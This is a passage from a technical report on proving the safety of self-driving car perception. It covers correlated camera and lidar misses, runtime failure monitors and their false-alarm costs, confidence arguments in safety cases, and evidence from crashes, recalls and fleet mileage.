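Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the joint failure rate from 1 to 11 in a million. They also calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Assuming independence therefore saves test data only if the team can justify the assumption in some other way, for example from the physics of the sensors.

Redundancy also increases false alarms if either of two channels can trigger the brakes, because the car then brakes for the false detections of both. A majority vote among three channels avoids much of this. Berk (2017) uses a model in which such a system fails when more than half of its sensors make an unacceptable error. With three independent channels that each miss 1 in 1,000, this happens about three times in a million, but this figure, too, is wrong when errors share a cause.

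### Do cameras, lidar and radar fail together?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between two networks' errors on small images of letters and everyday objects. When both networks were trained on the same pictures of letters, the correlation was 0.71. Using separate training data reduced it to about 0.58, while using a different network design made almost no difference. The tasks were simple, and both networks used the same kind of image.

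Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide figures for real sensors in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how often both would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

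| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The overall correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.4. Part of it comes from distance, since distant objects are hard for both. But within every distance band, the detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent, and the correlation is still about 0.16 within 10 metres. If two much better channels each missed 1 in 1,000 objects with a correlation of 0.16, they would both miss about 160 objects in a million, compared with one in a million if their misses were independent.

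These figures are unsuitable for a production car, because its detectors would be better and because Cao and colleagues count an object as missed if the predicted box overlaps it too little. The direction of the result is still hard to dismiss. A likely shared cause is that other objects block the view. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera and three lidar detectors, and all six did better when more of the object was visible.

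Radar works in fog and glare, but it is a weak third channel for detecting pedestrians. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that radar on the nuScenes vehicles missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians. In Cao and colleagues' data, 37% of pedestrians went undetected by both the camera and lidar detectors. Adding a radar with a 78% miss rate would lower that figure only to about 29%, even if its errors were independent of theirs. A better-placed radar could do more. It remains unclear how strongly radar errors correlate with those of the other sensors. Berk (2018) listed the dependence of errors between sensor types among the problems not yet fully solved.

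Some shared causes of failure arise after the sensors take their measurements. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays frames before the car combines them, and calibration faults that shift one sensor's measurements while every sensor still appears to work normally. If a camera's recorded direction is wrong by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to the side of their true position. Training can also create a shared cause, for example if both detectors learn from labels that leave out construction workers.

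The team should therefore count joint misses directly where possible, and use the measured rate instead of multiplying the channels' separate miss rates. Where joint misses are too rare to count, the team can estimate what share of each channel's misses has a known common cause and add a margin for unknown common causes.

### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes three purposes for run-time monitors. An ODD monitor checks whether the car is in permitted conditions, for example with a limit on rain. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume. A model-scope monitor is meant to predict when the detector it monitors is about to fail, in ordinary scenes as well as unusual ones.

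Model-scope monitoring, which looks for wrong outputs, is closest to what the safety case needs, because a detector may recognise a person in an unusual costume and miss one in an ordinary grey coat. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that researchers should evaluate monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar images.

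| What the monitor checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The image | SMIRK's autoencoder | It has no information about what this detector finds difficult |
| The detector's internal values | Comparison with patterns from training | Researchers disagree about which layers of the network to use |
| The output | Boxes that flicker, change class or have an implausible size | A person whom the detector never found leaves nothing to check |
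| Another sensor | Lidar points where the camera software reports free road | Both sensors may fail for the same reason |

Some detectors also estimate their own uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues write that the accurate methods need too much computation for a moving vehicle and the fast ones are too unreliable for safety-critical use. They also found conflicting results across the field. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several monitors performed poorly, despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

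### Three alarms in four frames

Two results from 2026 show how far monitors have come since the survey. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor designed to predict when a lidar detector will miss a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. It summarises the detector's internal values over several frames. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained at least one miss.

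The usual measure for such a monitor is AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen bad frame than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor reaches 1. Using several frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and the detector usually gives at least one of them high confidence.

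AUROC doesn't show what the monitor would do to a journey, but the false-alarm rates do.

| Bad frames caught | Good frames flagged | Frames flagged, out of 6,019 | Bad frames among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | about 1,680 | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | about 3,300 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 75.9% | about 4,740 | 3.6% |

The monitor raises an alarm in nearly four out of five frames when set to catch 95% of the bad ones. A car that slowed down at every alarm would make little progress. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a low-overhead additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism, and the figures support that description.

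In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) got a clearer improvement on everyday photographs. Their monitor compares the internal features of a YOLO detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects an image if the two sets of features diverge. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. With three monitors designed to recognise unfamiliar images, it found only about 65%, which supports Ferreira and colleagues' argument.

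But the 84.5% recall covers only the images that the monitor accepted, and the detector still missed about one person in six or seven in those. A car also has to avoid the people in the rejected images. In accepted images with rain, snow or fog, recall was 71.4%.

### What happens after the alarm

Even a false-alarm rate that sounds low can be too high for a car. *EvoEye* (2026), which tests monitors on the complete Apollo driving software, sets their thresholds to give false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. If a monitor made ten independent checks a second, a 1% rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour. A team can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but the delay uses up some of the time available before the brakes must take effect. In the example of the woman stepping off the kerb, the car had only 1.3 seconds for everything before that point.

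The vehicle's reaction to a monitor's warning may itself be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies don't examine what happens after the monitor raises a flag. Common reactions are to hand control to a person, who may not have enough time to take over, or to brake hard, which is risky on a motorway. Switching to a simpler driving program works only if that program can do without the faulty perception, and in a city it usually can't. A backup sensor helps if the original sensor failed, but not if the detector has never learned to recognise the object.

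An evaluation of the whole car should therefore measure three quantities that Ferreira and colleagues take from earlier work: the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. Suppose a car encounters 100,000 pedestrians and its detector dangerously misses 100 of them. A monitor catches 90 of these misses in time but also stops the car unnecessarily in 1% of the other encounters. The safety gained is 90 pedestrians protected, the remaining hazard is 10 pedestrians still missed, and the availability lost is 999 unnecessary stops. If one in a hundred of those stops caused a crash, the monitor would add about ten crashes, as many as the pedestrians it failed to protect.

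### The monitor has a miss rate too

The safety case has to include the monitor's own failures. The rate of dangerous misses that remain is

*P*(detector misses) × *P*(no timely reaction | detector misses).

The second factor must come from cases in which the detector actually missed a pedestrian. A monitor that recognises 90% of artificially blurred images may catch a much smaller share of the pedestrians that the detector misses in sharp images.

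Measuring the share of misses that a monitor catches also requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of misses, a team needs to see it catch 29 out of 29 independent misses (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting those misses takes about 29,000 pedestrians. Directly testing the combined claim, a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, would take 30,000. The monitor may make the car safer, but it hardly reduces the amount of ordinary test data needed to prove the claim.

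A team can collect misses faster by adding fog to images, covering part of the lens or searching for difficult scenes. It then has to argue that the monitor works equally well on misses that occur naturally. This is easier to argue when the cause is simple, such as a dirty lens, than when a network fails to detect a cyclist for no known reason.

### Confidence in the evidence

Each of these results needs a further argument before it can support a claim. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, mark six places in a safety case where such an argument belongs, from the assumptions about the ODD to the test results. They describe the link between a test and its claim as an implication: if the measured score exceeds its target, then the probability that the component meets its safety guarantee exceeds the required level. For the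 test data and results, they name four claims that the team has to support. In the pedestrian example, they look like this:

- The test images can reveal the faults that matter, such as a tendency to ignore people on crutches.
- The images represent the conditions in which the car will drive.
- The measured score is related to the safety requirement. Average precision failed this check in the stop-sign example.
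- The result extends to situations that the team did not test, including those with causes of failure that nobody has identified.

The fourth claim is the hardest to support, because nobody can deliberately include an unknown cause in a set of test images. Teams therefore combine measured miss rates with other evidence, such as searches for particular weaknesses and proof that training measures and monitors have an effect.

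Burton and colleagues searched for one such weakness in a small pedestrian detector. They covered the lower half of people in street images and looked at the parts of the network that usually respond to legs. One of these parts responded in 85% of the original images but only 5% of the covered ones. They conclude that counting misses would not have revealed this dependence and that the test data may need more people with hidden legs. This seems a good reason for further tests, but it doesn't show that the detector misses such people. In the paper's example image, the detector still finds the woman whose lower half is covered.

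Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for doubts part of the argument. It uses defeaters like those in the Adelard templates, and any that the team cannot answer stay on record as remaining risks. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. At each step of the argument, a team can only make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate it from other claims or support it with evidence. Side claims explain why each step is valid. For example, a step from test images to real streets needs a side claim that the two are similar enough.

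*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the University of Warwick and the company Wayve, applies Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving. It divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and then into smaller development steps. For each step, the team considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment, the categories factories use to trace quality problems. Under "measurements" for a pedestrian test, a reviewer might ask who checked the labels. The team records the answers in spreadsheets, which software can use to draw the argument as a diagram.

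Such a grid makes it harder to forget an entire topic. The paper also claims to identify a complete set of safety arguments, which is too strong, because a team can fill in all six headings and still overlook a van that blocks both sensors.

### The trouble with one number

Being 95% confident in each claim of a safety case does not by that alone justify 95% confidence that the car is safe, because the overall figure also depends on how the doubts are related. Suppose the case has ten claims, all of which must be true. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all the doubts come from one shared source, it could be 95%. In the worst case, where at most one claim can be wrong at a time, it is 50%.

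A statistical confidence level also leaves out doubts about the test itself. Suppose a detector passes the test with 30,000 pedestrians, and the team treats its miss rate as 1 in 10,000. The team also thinks there is a 10% chance that the test images are unlike the car's real surroundings, in which case the rate might be 1 in 100. The average miss rate it should expect is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0011,

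eleven times the figure from the test. Testing another 300,000 pedestrians from the same source would barely change this, whereas a few hundred from the streets where the car will drive might. A single confidence figure would hide this difference, and a recorded doubt about the source of the images would make it plain.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a running confidence score for the object detector in an automated valet parking system. Their Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link, combines current conditions such as fog and light with uncertainty about the data and the model. The score could help a car decide what to do, such as slow down when the score drops. But each probability in the network needs its own evidence, so the score depends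 on the safety case and cannot replace it.

### Evidence from the road

Official crash investigations give the most detailed view of how perception fails in use. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at roughly 70 km/h, and could have stopped in about 24 metres.

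The software classified the woman crossing the road at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect in time that she was walking into the car's lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

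A test that checked only whether the software detected something at her position would have passed. But the unstable classifications were a visible warning, and some of the output monitors in Ferreira and colleagues' survey check for such changes. Whether an alarm would have saved her depends on the response it triggered, since a distracted driver might not have reacted to an alert in time.

Mileage provides broader but less detailed evidence. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) without a human driver. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than with human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about the whole vehicle in those cities, and perception must have worked well to achieve that result. But the crash rate doesn't measure how often the detector misses people, because a missed person causes no crash if another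 sensor finds them or if they are standing safely on the pavement.

The same distance is about an eighth of the 750 million kilometres that the German calculation requires for deaths. Injuries are roughly a hundred times more common, so a fleet can produce convincing figures for them much sooner. Both figures also combine many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the latest version.

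Recalls can point to a particular weakness. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A detector could plausibly miss a thin chain across a driveway, but a collision report alone can't show whether that happened or whether the planner misjudged the chain. An assessor needs the recorded sensor data and the detector's output to tell which. The recall also shows that a fleet differs from a group of human drivers, because every car with the same software can make the same mistake.

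Fleets could provide evidence about misses that cause no crash. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* examines a way to estimate each sensor's error rate by comparing the sensors with one another, and checks it against human labels and a high-resolution lidar. This would let a carmaker use data from millions of kilometres of driving that would be too expensive to label. But the comparison works only where the sensors disagree. If the camera and the lidar both miss the same person, the data look the same as they would if the road were empty.
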